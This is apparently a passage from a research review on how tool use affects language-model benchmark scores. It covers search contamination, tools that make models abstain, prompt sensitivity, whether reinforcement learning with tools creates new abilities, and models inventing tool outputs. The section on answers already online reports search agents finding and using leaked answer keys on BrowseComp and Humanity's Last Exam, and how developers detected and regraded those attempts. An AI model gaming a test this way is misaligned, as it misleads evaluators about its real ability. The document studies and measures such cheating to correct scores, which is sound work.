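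They then split the drop by adding one element of tool use at a time. For Qwen3-4B, changing the prompt format lowered the score by 0.6 points. Letting the model call a fake calculator that returned nothing useful lowered it by another 54.2, and replacing the fake with a real one recovered 21.4. The 54.2-point drop probably overstates the effect of making calls, since a broken calculator is itself an obstacle, but the net loss of 33 points doesn't depend on that step. If training only taught this model to use a calculator without hurting its answers, its score with tools could rise by 33 points while its tool-free score stayed the same. The tool-free test would have shown none of that improvement, yet it would have predicted the final score almost exactly.

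## The view that scores with tools are misleading too

A score with tools doesn't show how a model got its answers, though both views so far assume it is the true score and differ from this one in considering only how much of it a test without tools can capture. Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of hard questions correctly using a search engine. One finds most of its answers on the web. The other remembers many of them, searches only to confirm them, and takes a few more from a website that prints the test with its solutions. The first model will probably do much better on a question that nobody has written about yet, but a reader who sees only the two scores can't know this.

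The third view is that scores with tools are often mixtures of this kind. A tool can also lower a model's score by distracting it, and which of two models scores higher may depend on how the tester happened to phrase the questions.

### Search tests that a good memory can pass

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models without any tools on four benchmarks for search agents: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, Humanity's Last Exam, and GAIA (a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants). Across 24 combinations of model and benchmark, pass@4 (at least one right answer in four attempts) averaged 38.9% and ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%.

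Comparing how well two models search requires their scores without tools as well as with them. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5, an open Chinese model, solved 73.0% of the questions with search and 44.5% without tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 69.8% with search and 20.4% without tools. Search therefore added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek, although the two look about equally good at searching if judged only by their scores with search.

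The researchers also tested what happens when a search can't succeed. BrowseComp-Plus, the variant with a fixed document collection, labels the documents that support each answer. The researchers deleted those documents and left the irrelevant ones, including some that look relevant. Six models that had averaged 26.1% without tools averaged 6.2% when they searched the remaining documents. MiniMax fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

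The researchers conclude that the models use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. The result doesn't clearly support this. A model that used search only for confirmation could have kept its first guess when it found no support, and it would have scored about as well as it did without tools. Instead, the models gave up correct guesses, which is reasonable when the library normally contains the answer. The search logs are better evidence for the researchers' interpretation. In more than half of the queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. When a search returned a supporting document, the models used its evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

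To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers had annotators write 335 new questions. Each depends on a fact published in the previous 90 days, such as a newly disclosed software vulnerability. The researchers excluded widely covered events and any question that one of three other annotators could solve within 30 minutes.

Every model scored below 2% on these questions without tools. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The drop is given as 25 to 40 points in the paper's abstract, but it ranges from 13.8 to 35.8 in the results table. The new questions don't seem harder in themselves. Human searchers, who had to try for at least two hours before giving up, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones.

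The table covers the six models from the deleted-documents test. The first column is pass@4, and the scores with search are averages over four attempts.

| Model | BrowseComp-Plus, no tools | BrowseComp, search | New questions, search | Drop with search (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
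| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

MiniMax dropped slightly less than GLM 5.1, although it had answered about twice as many questions from memory. If memory explained the whole drop, MiniMax should have dropped by far the most, so something else probably contributes. For example, recent and obscure pages may be harder to reach with the agents' search and page-reading tools than with an ordinary browser.

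The models' ranking changed too. GLM 5.1 was 16.6 points ahead of DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp and 3.7 points behind it on the new questions. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new benchmark was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With so few models, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Answers that are already online

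A model with a browser can also find a copy of the test online. OpenAI acknowledged this in a footnote to its announcement of o3 and o4-mini. For tests with browsing, the company blocked websites where it had seen its models cheat before. It also had a second reasoning model read every attempt in full and flag any that used a page whose main purpose was to give the exact answer to that question, such as a leaked grading key. OpenAI counted every flagged attempt as wrong. The rules allowed a manual or a scientific paper that happened to contain the answer, because a diligent person might consult it too.

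Counting every answer a model got by cheating as wrong can overcorrect, because the model might have solved some of the questions anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 11 BrowseComp questions that a team of agents had solved in an unintended way, which the company found after improving its cheating detection. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

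On Humanity's Last Exam, the improved detection caught three more cases and lowered Opus 4.6's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. The page *Humanity's Last Exam*, from unofficial notes on the system card of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists Opus 4.6 at 40.0% without tools. The correction of 0.1 points is much smaller than the 13-point difference between the scores with and without tools, but it covers only the cases that the original filters missed, so it doesn't show how high the score would have been with no filters.

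According to the same notes, the company tested Mythos Preview with a blocklist on its search tool and page reader. Opus 4.6 then reviewed all the transcripts for answers taken from sources about the exam, and the company regraded confirmed cases as wrong.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tried to measure how much such leaks raise scores. They mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. They distinguished three kinds of leak. In the mildest, the search results include a site that probably hosts the benchmark. In the second, the agent opens a page that contains the question or its source text but no answer. In the worst, the page contains both the question and the answer.

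They detected the first kind by matching web addresses and the second by measuring the longest stretch of text that a page shares with the question. For the third, they had DeepSeek V4 Pro judge the pages. Compared with human labels on one of the six sets, it found 83.3% of the real cases and raised no false alarms.

To see which leaks help, they borrowed a model from medical statistics that researchers normally use to study how long patients survive:

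h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + β₃x₃(t))

Here h(t) is the chance that the agent reaches its first correct answer at turn t, given that it hasn't done so before, and h₀(t) is the same chance without any leak. Each x stands for one kind of leak and changes from 0 to 1 once that leak has occurred. The leak then multiplies the agent's chance by exp(β). For pages that contained the answer, this factor ranged from 2.2 to 8.9 across the question sets. For suspicious search results, it was below 1 on five of the six sets. An earlier study by Han and colleagues (2025) detected leaks only by looking for addresses on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. That method would flag many rollouts in which the agent gained nothing.

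Wang and colleagues report that leaks can raise scores by up to 4% on medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure seems to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which it got no suspicious search results (20.8%). But Wang and colleagues also found that such results alone don't reliably help. The agent opened a page with the answer for three of the 149 questions. Even if it would otherwise have failed all three, its score would have been only two points lower.

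Leaks were much more common on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The agent found a page with the answer for about 24% of the questions. Leaving those questions out lowers its accuracy from about 87% to 85%. This is a rough estimate of the leaks' effect, because the leaked questions may not be typical. Web search had raised the agent's score by 15 points, so leaked answers probably account for only a modest part of that gain.

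Frequent leaks don't necessarily raise a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from a US medical licensing exam. It scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so the leaks could have added very little.

### Tools that keep a model from answering

Models that haven't been trained to use tools often do worse when they try to use a code interpreter. But Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, found that models stop answering easy questions just because a tool is available, even though they never call it.

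The test has 500 pairs of questions across ten domains, with one tool per domain. In the weather domain, for example, the tool looks up current conditions. One question in each pair needs the tool, such as what the weather is in Paris now. The other is a simple question on the same subject that the tool is not meant for, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Six models answered the simple questions with and without access to the tool.

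The models got 98.2% of the simple questions right without the tool and 63.5% with it. The last column of the table gives the score after the researchers added an instruction, which is discussed below.

| Model | No tool | Tool offered | Share of attempts with a call | Tool offered, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
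| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |

Flash-Lite lost 76 points but called the tool in fewer than 8% of attempts, so at least 68 of those points came from attempts without a call. In one such attempt, it replied that it could only provide weather information instead of naming the anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed. It had answered correctly when it had no tool. Llama, however, called the tool in three quarters of its attempts, so unnecessary calls may explain most of its lost answers.

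The subject also mattered. The median model answered only 37% of the questions about indefinite integrals when it had a tool for definite integrals. With a unit converter, the median was 91%. Paturi and colleagues suggest that a tool does the most damage when its job is closest to the question, but the unit converter doesn't fit this well. One of its simple questions asks how many meters are in a kilometer, which the converter could answer directly, although the researchers meant to exclude questions that the tool could answer.

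In another test, the conversation already included a successful tool call. The models recovered 410 of the 1,056 correct answers they had lost when the tool first appeared, but they lost another 232 that they had still got right before the call.

Much of the loss is easy to repair. When the researchers added an instruction saying that tools are optional and don't limit the questions a model may answer, the average rose from 63.5% to 88.0%. They warn that the instruction can discourage necessary tool calls, and GPT-OSS did call the tool less often on the questions that required it. But across all six models, the average on those questions rose from about 80% to 88%, mainly because Llama improved from 35.0% to 87.2%.

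The experiment is limited because it ran each question once per condition, used a single narrow tool, and included no current flagship models. Two of the six models were almost unaffected, which suggests that developers can avoid the problem, although the study doesn't explain how those two differ from the others.

Paturi and colleagues recommend that every evaluation with tools include a matched control without them. This use of the tool-free test is missing from the first two views. Without the control, a tester would probably conclude from Flash-Lite's score of 23.4% that the model has very little knowledge of these subjects.

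### Rankings that change with the wording

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that tools often make comparisons between models less stable when the instructions are reworded. Tools might be expected to have the opposite effect, because a calculator gives the same result however the user phrases the question. The study tested six open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on questions about molecules, graphs, written music, financial tables and mathematics, using five wordings of the instructions.

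In one example, Qwen3-8B had to count the non-hydrogen atoms in a molecule and had a tool that does this. It called the tool under four of the five wordings and was right each time. Under the fifth, it started counting in text, ran out of tokens and got the answer wrong.

To measure the effect on a comparison between models a and b, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculate the spread

S = max D(w) − min D(w)

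where D(w) is a's accuracy minus b's under wording w. If a leads by 8 points under one wording and trails by 4 under another, the spread is 12 points. In the molecule domain, the median spread was 17 points when the models could decide whether to call a tool. It was only 2 points when the prompt already contained the tool's result.

Each comparison in the molecule domain is between two models given the same way of writing the molecule. Tools widened the spread between the models, relative to reasoning in text, in 37 of these 60 comparisons, and in between a quarter and two fifths of the comparisons in the other domains. With tools, the ranking of some pairs also reversed depending on the wording, with each model leading by more than five points under at least one wording. This happened to four of the 15 pairs in the molecule domain, four in music and two in mathematics. No pair reversed without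 tools.

The explanation in the molecule domain is mostly that the wording affects how often a model calls the tool. Its accuracy under any wording is

acc = a₀ + c · (a₁ − a₀)

where c is the share of attempts with a call, a₁ is the accuracy in those attempts and a₀ is the accuracy in the rest. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time when it calls the tool and 50% when it doesn't. If it calls in 90% of attempts, it scores about 93%, and if it calls in 50%, it scores 74%. A rival that always calls would score 98% under both wordings, so its lead would grow from 5 points to 24.

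Asking for only the answer often made models call tools less. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on nearly every graph question under one wording and on fewer than a third under another. Removing the clause about the form of the answer eliminated most of this difference. No single wording was the worst for every model, so testers can't fix the problem by avoiding one bad prompt.

The effect disappeared in the molecule domain under two changes. The main tests required models to write their tool calls as plain lines of text. Three models also took the test through their native interfaces, the structured format for tool calls that comes with each model, and all three called the tool every time. Tools had widened 10 of 12 comparisons relative to direct answers under the plain-text format, but they widened none under the native interface. The effect also disappeared in another group of three models when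 they were given a second description of the tools, although a third description still left nine of 12 comparisons wider.

Native interfaces helped less elsewhere. The number of wider comparisons fell from four to one out of nine for graphs, and from six to four out of nine for tables. A model can call a table-reading tool every time and still make mistakes, because it has to combine the values the tool returns. In the table domain, tools that always replied "no information" widened more comparisons than working tools did. Several models kept calling these empty tools until they reached the limit, so some of the instability came from the tool-calling loop.

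These results probably overstate the problem for commercial products, which normally use native interfaces. The models were also fairly small, and the Qwen3 models ran with their reasoning mode off. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski turned it on for Qwen3-8B, in most attempts the model reasoned in text instead of calling a tool. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about large models trained through reinforcement learning to call tools as they reason. Even for the models tested, a buyer who picked the best one under a single wording would lose about three points of accuracy in music and less than one point in the other domains.

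### Which faults users would notice

Defenders of tests with tools can reply that these are faults of particular tests. Testers can write fresh questions, block leaked answers, use the native interface and try several wordings. Tests without tools need similar care. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested graph questions without tools. When they scored answers by the first token of the response, a common shortcut, the median spread was 25 points. It fell to 5 when they read the answer from a separate line at the end.

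Some of the remedies have drawbacks. Questions about recent events have to be replaced regularly, because later models may learn the facts in training. Wang and colleagues recommend testing all agents in the same isolated collection of documents, which prevents leaks but also removes much of what makes the live web difficult. They also want developers to publish the agents' searches and the pages they opened, which would let others check for leaks without changing the test.

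The other reply is that many of the same factors affect deployed models. People phrase their requests in all sorts of ways, so an average over several wordings is closer to the performance they get than the score with the best wording. Memory also helps in real use. If a model remembers the right answer and finds a page that confirms it, the user gets a correct answer with a source. Memory helps less with questions about last month's events, so a BrowseComp score is too high an estimate of how well the model will answer them.

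This reply fails for leaked answers, because a user with a new problem has no answer key to find. It works best for suppressed answers. If a company offers Flash-Lite to its customers with one narrow tool and no other instructions, 23.4% is a fair estimate of how often it will answer simple questions like those in the study. The tool-free score of 99.4% accurately measures what the model knows, but it would overstate how often the company's customers get an answer by 76 points.

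## Does training with tools add new abilities or only reliability?

Suppose a model with a search engine answers a question correctly in 2 of 64 attempts before reinforcement learning and in 40 of 64 afterward. Training has made it more reliable, but a tester who ran 64 attempts before training could have seen that the model was sometimes able to answer the question. If the count instead rises from 0 to 40, the tester would have seen no sign of that ability before training.

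If training with tools only makes existing successes more frequent, testers can estimate the results of training by giving the untrained model the tools and sampling it many times. That estimate will be too low if training adds new abilities.

### Repeated sampling in text and with code

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions given text-only reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training questions from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered pass@256, the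 share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts.

By contrast, a 7B model fine-tuned to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above the same model before fine-tuning, however many attempts both had. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* reports the same result for this model with up to 640 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems, and that further reinforcement learning did not raise pass@k.

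One objection is that pass@k counts lucky answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that untrained models often reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and proposes counting an attempt only if the answer is correct and a second model approves the reasoning. But luck probably doesn't explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge.

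Others have changed the training. The method in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher, and then applies reinforcement learning. It raised both pass@1 and pass@256. This is compatible with the original finding, because the teacher supplies something the model lacked. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that new abilities come from the search, interaction or new information that accompanies reinforcement learning, not from the rewards alone. Tool results are new information, so training with tools might succeed where text-only training fails. Yue and colleagues also suggested that interacting with an environment over many turns could overcome the limit.

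*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report, describes a test in which the untrained model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The team cancelled a longer training run because of this result, although the report warns that the sample was small and that other training recipes might do better.

Early evidence with a code interpreter resembled the text-only result. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) tested a 7B mathematics model on four sets of competition problems. At large k, the untrained model with a prompt to use code had the highest pass@k, above the model trained by reinforcement learning to use code. (*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* reprints part of this experiment, so the two reports count as one result.)

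Xu and Wang's calculator experiment fits this too. With a calculator, training with RLOO, a relative of GRPO, raised the share of Countdown puzzles the model solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) by only 0.3 points, to 74.0%. A version trained with RLOO but no calculator reached 66.6%, so the calculator raised pass@16 more than reinforcement learning did.

### Counting attempts and tool rounds

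A model using a calculator or a short program usually needs only one or two calls. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that training may have a different effect when each call depends on the last. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model has to look up who directed the film before it can search for that person's nationality. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts won't help much.

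They therefore measure PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use up to T rounds of tool calls. With T = 0, this is ordinary pass@k without tools. They made n = 64 attempts per question at each value of T and used the estimator

PASS@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where c is the number of correct attempts and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Two successes in 64 give 3% at k = 1, 44% at k = 16 and 100% at k = 64. At k = 64 there is only one possible group, so one lucky success counts as much as 64.

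Zhai and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 training questions from HotpotQA. Half were comparison questions, which need two independent searches, and half were two-step questions like the one about the director. One copy learned by imitating one example rollout per question. Another learned through GRPO, with a reward only for a correct answer. For each question, the search tool returned the best match from ten paragraphs, two of which contained the evidence.

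The table shows how many of 100 test questions of each type the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. The model could search up to five times on the HotpotQA questions. The mathematics problems, which neither form of training included, served as a control.

| Questions | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparison, with search | 82 | 85 | 86 |
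| Two-step, with search | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On two-step questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning gained five questions and lost one, while the model trained by imitation gained three and lost seven. With one attempt, the untrained model scored 36.3% and the reinforcement learning model 33.5%. The reinforcement learning model took the lead at about four attempts, and its lead grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with tools "genuinely enlarges the agent's capability boundary".

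### Five gained, one lost

This is weak evidence for such a broad claim. If training had no real effect on which questions the model can solve, each changed question would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and six changes would split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time (two-sided sign test).

The comparison questions also split five to one, and including them makes the total ten to two and lowers the figure to about 4%. But most comparison questions have only two possible answers, so a model with 64 attempts can easily get one right by guessing. The control also suggests that the results are noisy, because the model trained by imitation gained five mathematics problems and lost none, although its training contained no mathematics.

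A question that a model rarely solves can count as solved in one set of attempts and unsolved in another by chance. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. Zhai and colleagues simulated new sets of attempts from the success rates they had observed. In these simulations, the trained model alone solved two to eight two-step questions, and the untrained model alone solved one to five, so the ranges overlap. A copy of the trained model saved after 850 of the 1,000 training steps solved only 78 two-step questions, so three of the four questions in the net gain appeared in the last 150 steps.

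The drop in single-attempt accuracy is odd, because single-attempt success is what the reward measures. Zhai and colleagues interpret the drop as the model giving up reliability to gain ability. It could also mean that the trained model had become slightly more varied, since it produced an average of 45.5 different search sequences per question, compared with 40.1 for the untrained model. Sampling the untrained model at a higher temperature, which makes its choices more random, might have had a similar effect, but Zhai and colleagues tested only one temperature, which they name as a limitation.

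The paper's formal definition of expansion also requires a question that the untrained model could not solve with any number of attempts, which 64 attempts can't establish. Its own explanation, that reinforcement learning "reweights" strategies the untrained model already had, suggests that more attempts should eventually have found the same solutions. On the five questions gained through training, the untrained model usually found the right first paragraph but then searched for the wrong thing, for instance by rephrasing the original question. The trained model copied the name it needed into the next query.

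### Imitation on the same questions

The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine two-step questions that the model trained by imitation did not, and the reverse was true for one question. If the two methods worked equally well, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time, although this was one of several comparisons in the study. The evidence that imitation made the model worse than it had been before training is much weaker. The model solved seven questions only before imitation training and three only after it, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 34% of the time.

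Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning signal, because both models saw the same 200 questions. But the models got very different amounts of practice. Imitation training went through 200 examples three times, in about 12 minutes. Reinforcement learning took 55 hours and used 16 rollouts in each of its 1,000 steps.

The examples were also narrow. Zhai and colleagues built them from HotpotQA's annotations with a fixed template for each question type. After imitation, the model tried only 14.7 different search sequences per question, about a third as many as before. In Yue and colleagues' test, training on DeepSeek-R1's long and varied solutions widened the model's range instead. The result is good evidence against training on a few templated rollouts, but little evidence about imitation of a strong model.

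*KARL* (2026) compares imitation with reinforcement learning on a much larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM 4.5 Air. One version imitated rollouts from two specialized search agents, and another learned both agents' tasks through reinforcement learning. Combining more parallel attempts raised the imitation model's score from 69.1 to 75.3 on the tasks it was trained for, but only from 59.4 to 59.6 on other search tasks. The model trained by reinforcement learning improved on both kinds of task. Reinforcement learning had also produced the two specialized agents, so this comparison tests how best to pass on skills that a model has already learned through reinforcement learning.

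### The same questions without search

Zhai and colleagues' appendix also gives scores at T = 0, which show directly what a test without tools would have missed. The table gives single-attempt accuracy.

| Questions | Searches allowed | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 0 | 1.5% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| Comparison | 5 | 18.6% | 39.8% | 27.8% |
| Two-step | 0 | 1.1% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
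| Two-step | 5 | 36.3% | 27.4% | 33.5% |

On two-step questions, the three models rank in the opposite order without tools from their order with search. The model trained by imitation is first without search and last with it. This is also true of that model with 64 attempts, when it scores 20% without search, compared with 9% for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 3% for the model before training.

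On comparison questions, reinforcement learning mainly taught the model not to be harmed by extra searches, much as Ma and colleagues' models learned not to be harmed by the crop tool. With a limit of two searches, the untrained model scored 31.6% and the trained one 29.9%. When the limit rose to five, the untrained model dropped to 18.6%, while the trained one fell only to 27.8%, a lead of 9.2 points. Training also raised the tool-free score by 6.8 points, but a test without tools can't measure the harm from extra searches.

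The drop from 31.6% to 18.6% also conflicts with the paper's proof that PASS@(k,T) can't fall as T rises. Like Lin and Xu's theorem, the proof assumes that a model ignores tools when they wouldn't help.

The T = 0 scores are also suspiciously low. The untrained model got only 6% of the comparison questions right at least once in 64 attempts, although guessing between two options would get nearly all of them. It probably wasn't answering most of the time. The prompt for the HotpotQA questions tells the model that it has a search tool, so it may have tried to search when no searches were allowed. If so, part of the rise to 24% after reinforcement learning and 67% after imitation comes from learning to give an answer at all. A prompt that didn't mention the tool would have been a fairer test without tools.

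### Larger models and longer tasks

*KARL* offers some support for new abilities at a larger scale. After GLM 4.5 Air went through three rounds of reinforcement learning on open-ended biomedical questions, the better of its two attempts scored higher on average than the best of 16 by the original model. But these are graded scores, so better answers to questions the model could already handle would raise them too. Sixteen attempts is also a low limit, since the untrained models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed tens or hundreds to catch up with the trained ones.

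*KARL* also looked at search questions that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts. After training on other questions, the model solved 37.2% of these previously failed questions at least once in 16 attempts. *KARL* calls this "direct evidence" of expanded capabilities, but the test has no control in which the original model tries again. If the original model had a 3% chance of solving such a question on each attempt, it would fail all 16 attempts 61% of the time, and would succeed at least once in a second set of 16 attempts 39% of the time. Some of the 37.2% is therefore probably due to chance.

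Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide a better replication in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in four interactive environments, and report that the trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. The advantage depended on how many turns the model could take. The table gives the 8B model's pass@8 before and after GRPO, with a quarter of the maximum turns and with all of them.

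| Environment (maximum turns) | Untrained, quarter | Trained, quarter | Untrained, all | Trained, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, a grid puzzle (70) | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT, programming (10) | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| BFCL, function calls (24) | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| InterCode-SQL, database queries (10) | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

With a quarter of the turns, the trained model scored below the untrained model in all four environments. This seems to come from training with a single generous turn limit. When Zhu and colleagues varied the limit at random during training, the 8B model scored 45.5% on programming with a quarter of the turns, slightly above the untrained model.

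They also compared single decisions made by the 4B model before and after training in identical situations. The trained version made the better choice in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of FrozenLake situations. When they inserted a mistake just before the decision, the figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Training had mostly taught the model to recover from errors, which takes extra turns.

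Better recovery from errors makes a model more reliable at each step, which can look like a new ability over a long task. Suppose the untrained model has an 80% chance at each step of staying on course or getting back to it, and the trained model has a 95% chance. The untrained model completes a two-step task 64% of the time and the trained model 90%, so a few attempts are enough to show that both can do it. On a 40-step task, the trained model succeeds about once in eight attempts and the untrained one about once in 7,500. A tester who gave the untrained model its tools and 64 attempts would almost certainly conclude that it couldn't do the task.

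## What training with tools does to performance without them

Training with a code interpreter can give a model habits that are useless without one. For example, when asked in a test without tools how many numbers up to 10,000 are divisible by the sum of their digits, the model may still write a Python loop that nothing will run. Its score then reflects both the missing tool and the unfamiliar conditions, so the gap between its scores with and without the tool will make the tool look more valuable than it is.

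If training instead leaves the model's reasoning in text intact, a tool-free test measures the same model without its tools. The most detailed evidence on which of these happens comes from Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*. They taught two of Alibaba's reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-30B-Thinking, to run Python as they reason, and named the resulting models TRICE-4B and TRICE-30B.

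### Offering Python before any training

Merely offering Python made the original models worse. The table gives accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of mathematics problems harder than those on the AIME, across 400 attempts per condition. It includes Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which doesn't write a long chain of thought.

| Model | No Python | Python offered | Calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3% | 50.3% | 0.07 |
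| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0% | 58.0% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3% | 39.5% | 1.38 |

Qwen3-30B-Thinking got 32 fewer answers right with Python available, but it made at most two calls in 400 attempts, so bad calls can't explain the loss. The share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts also fell, from 79% to 68%. The prompt itself most likely disrupted its reasoning, much as offering a narrow tool stopped some of Paturi and colleagues' models from answering simple questions. The 4B model got only 16 fewer answers right, which could be partly due to chance.

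In Cheng and colleagues' table, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model, had the largest drop of the three. This seems to contradict their claim that reasoning models have this weakness and ordinary instruction-following models don't. However, Qwen3-30B-Instruct called Python more than once per attempt on average, so clumsy calls may have caused some of its drop.

When the 30B reasoning model did call Python, it tended to do so too late to help. One problem asks how many different necklaces of 16 red and blue beads have no three neighboring beads of the same color, counting necklaces that match after a rotation or flip as one. A standard method is to add up the number of arrangements that each of the 32 rotations and flips leaves unchanged, then divide by 32. The model did this in text and got 2,420 / 32 = 75.625, which must be wrong because the answer is a whole number.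 It then called Python once, but the program used the same wrong assumptions and rounded the result down, and the model answered 75. TRICE-30B later used Python to compute the counts themselves, got a total of 2,816, and correctly answered 88.

### Imitation and invented outputs

Training began with supervised fine-tuning on rollouts by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Cheng and colleagues compared two sets of examples for the 4B model, one in which every rollout was generated with Python available and one that also included text-only solutions. The table gives the results on BeyondAIME. An answer is cut off if the model reaches the token limit before it finishes.

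| Fine-tuning examples | Accuracy, no Python | Cut off, no Python | Accuracy with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.3% | 0% | 50.3% |
| Python rollouts only | 34.1% | 44% | 53.5% |
| Python and text-only rollouts | 49.0% | 19% | 53.0% |

When the model trained on Python rollouts alone, the tool gap went from −4.0 points to 19.4. Most of that change came from a 20.2-point fall in its tool-free score, while its score with Python rose by only 3.2 points. The final gap alone would therefore overstate how much the model had learned to get out of Python.

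The model had learned a routine of writing code, reading the output and reasoning from it, and it carried on with the routine when nothing supplied the output. One BeyondAIME problem asks for the smallest positive integer that can't be written as a sum of exactly 7,263 powers of two, each with a plus or minus sign. The fine-tuned model decided to try small cases first and wrote a complete Python function for sums of four terms. It then made up the result, according to which four terms can't produce 31. A real run would have found 16 + 8 + 8 − 1 = 31. (The smallest number that four terms can't produce is 171.)

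The model treated the invented output as evidence, invented another output for five terms, and arrived at a false general formula. Later in the same attempt, it wrote more than 1,500 nearly identical lines of code, each followed by the remark that the result was the same, until it hit the limit of 81,920 tokens without giving an answer.

Unfinished answers seem to account for most of the lost accuracy. If all the truncated answers were wrong, the model was right on about 61% of the answers it completed (34.1 out of 56), compared with 54.3% for the original model, which completed all of them. The completed problems were probably easier on average, so this doesn't show that the model's reasoning had improved. But it does suggest that the 34.1% score reflects the model's tendency to leave answers unfinished more than what it could work out in text.

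Adding text-only examples restored most of the tool-free score and barely lowered the score with Python. On HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, the score with Python rose from 75.0% to 78.3%. This fits the explanation that the model had to be trained to recognize when it had no interpreter. Part of the drop in the tool-free score may have come from copying another model's style of reasoning, with or without code. Fine-tuning on GPT-OSS-120B's text-only solutions alone would have separated the two effects.

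Invented tools can also appear after training that involves no tools. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) measured tool hallucination, in which a model makes up or misuses a tool, and found that it became more common after reinforcement learning on either tool tasks or pure mathematics. Further tests linked the increase more closely to reasoning itself than to reinforcement learning in general. Text-only practice may therefore not fully solve the problem. The endless loops did come from the fine-tuning, however, since the original Qwen3-4B-Thinking finished every answer on BeyondAIME without tools.

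### The rest of the TRICE recipe

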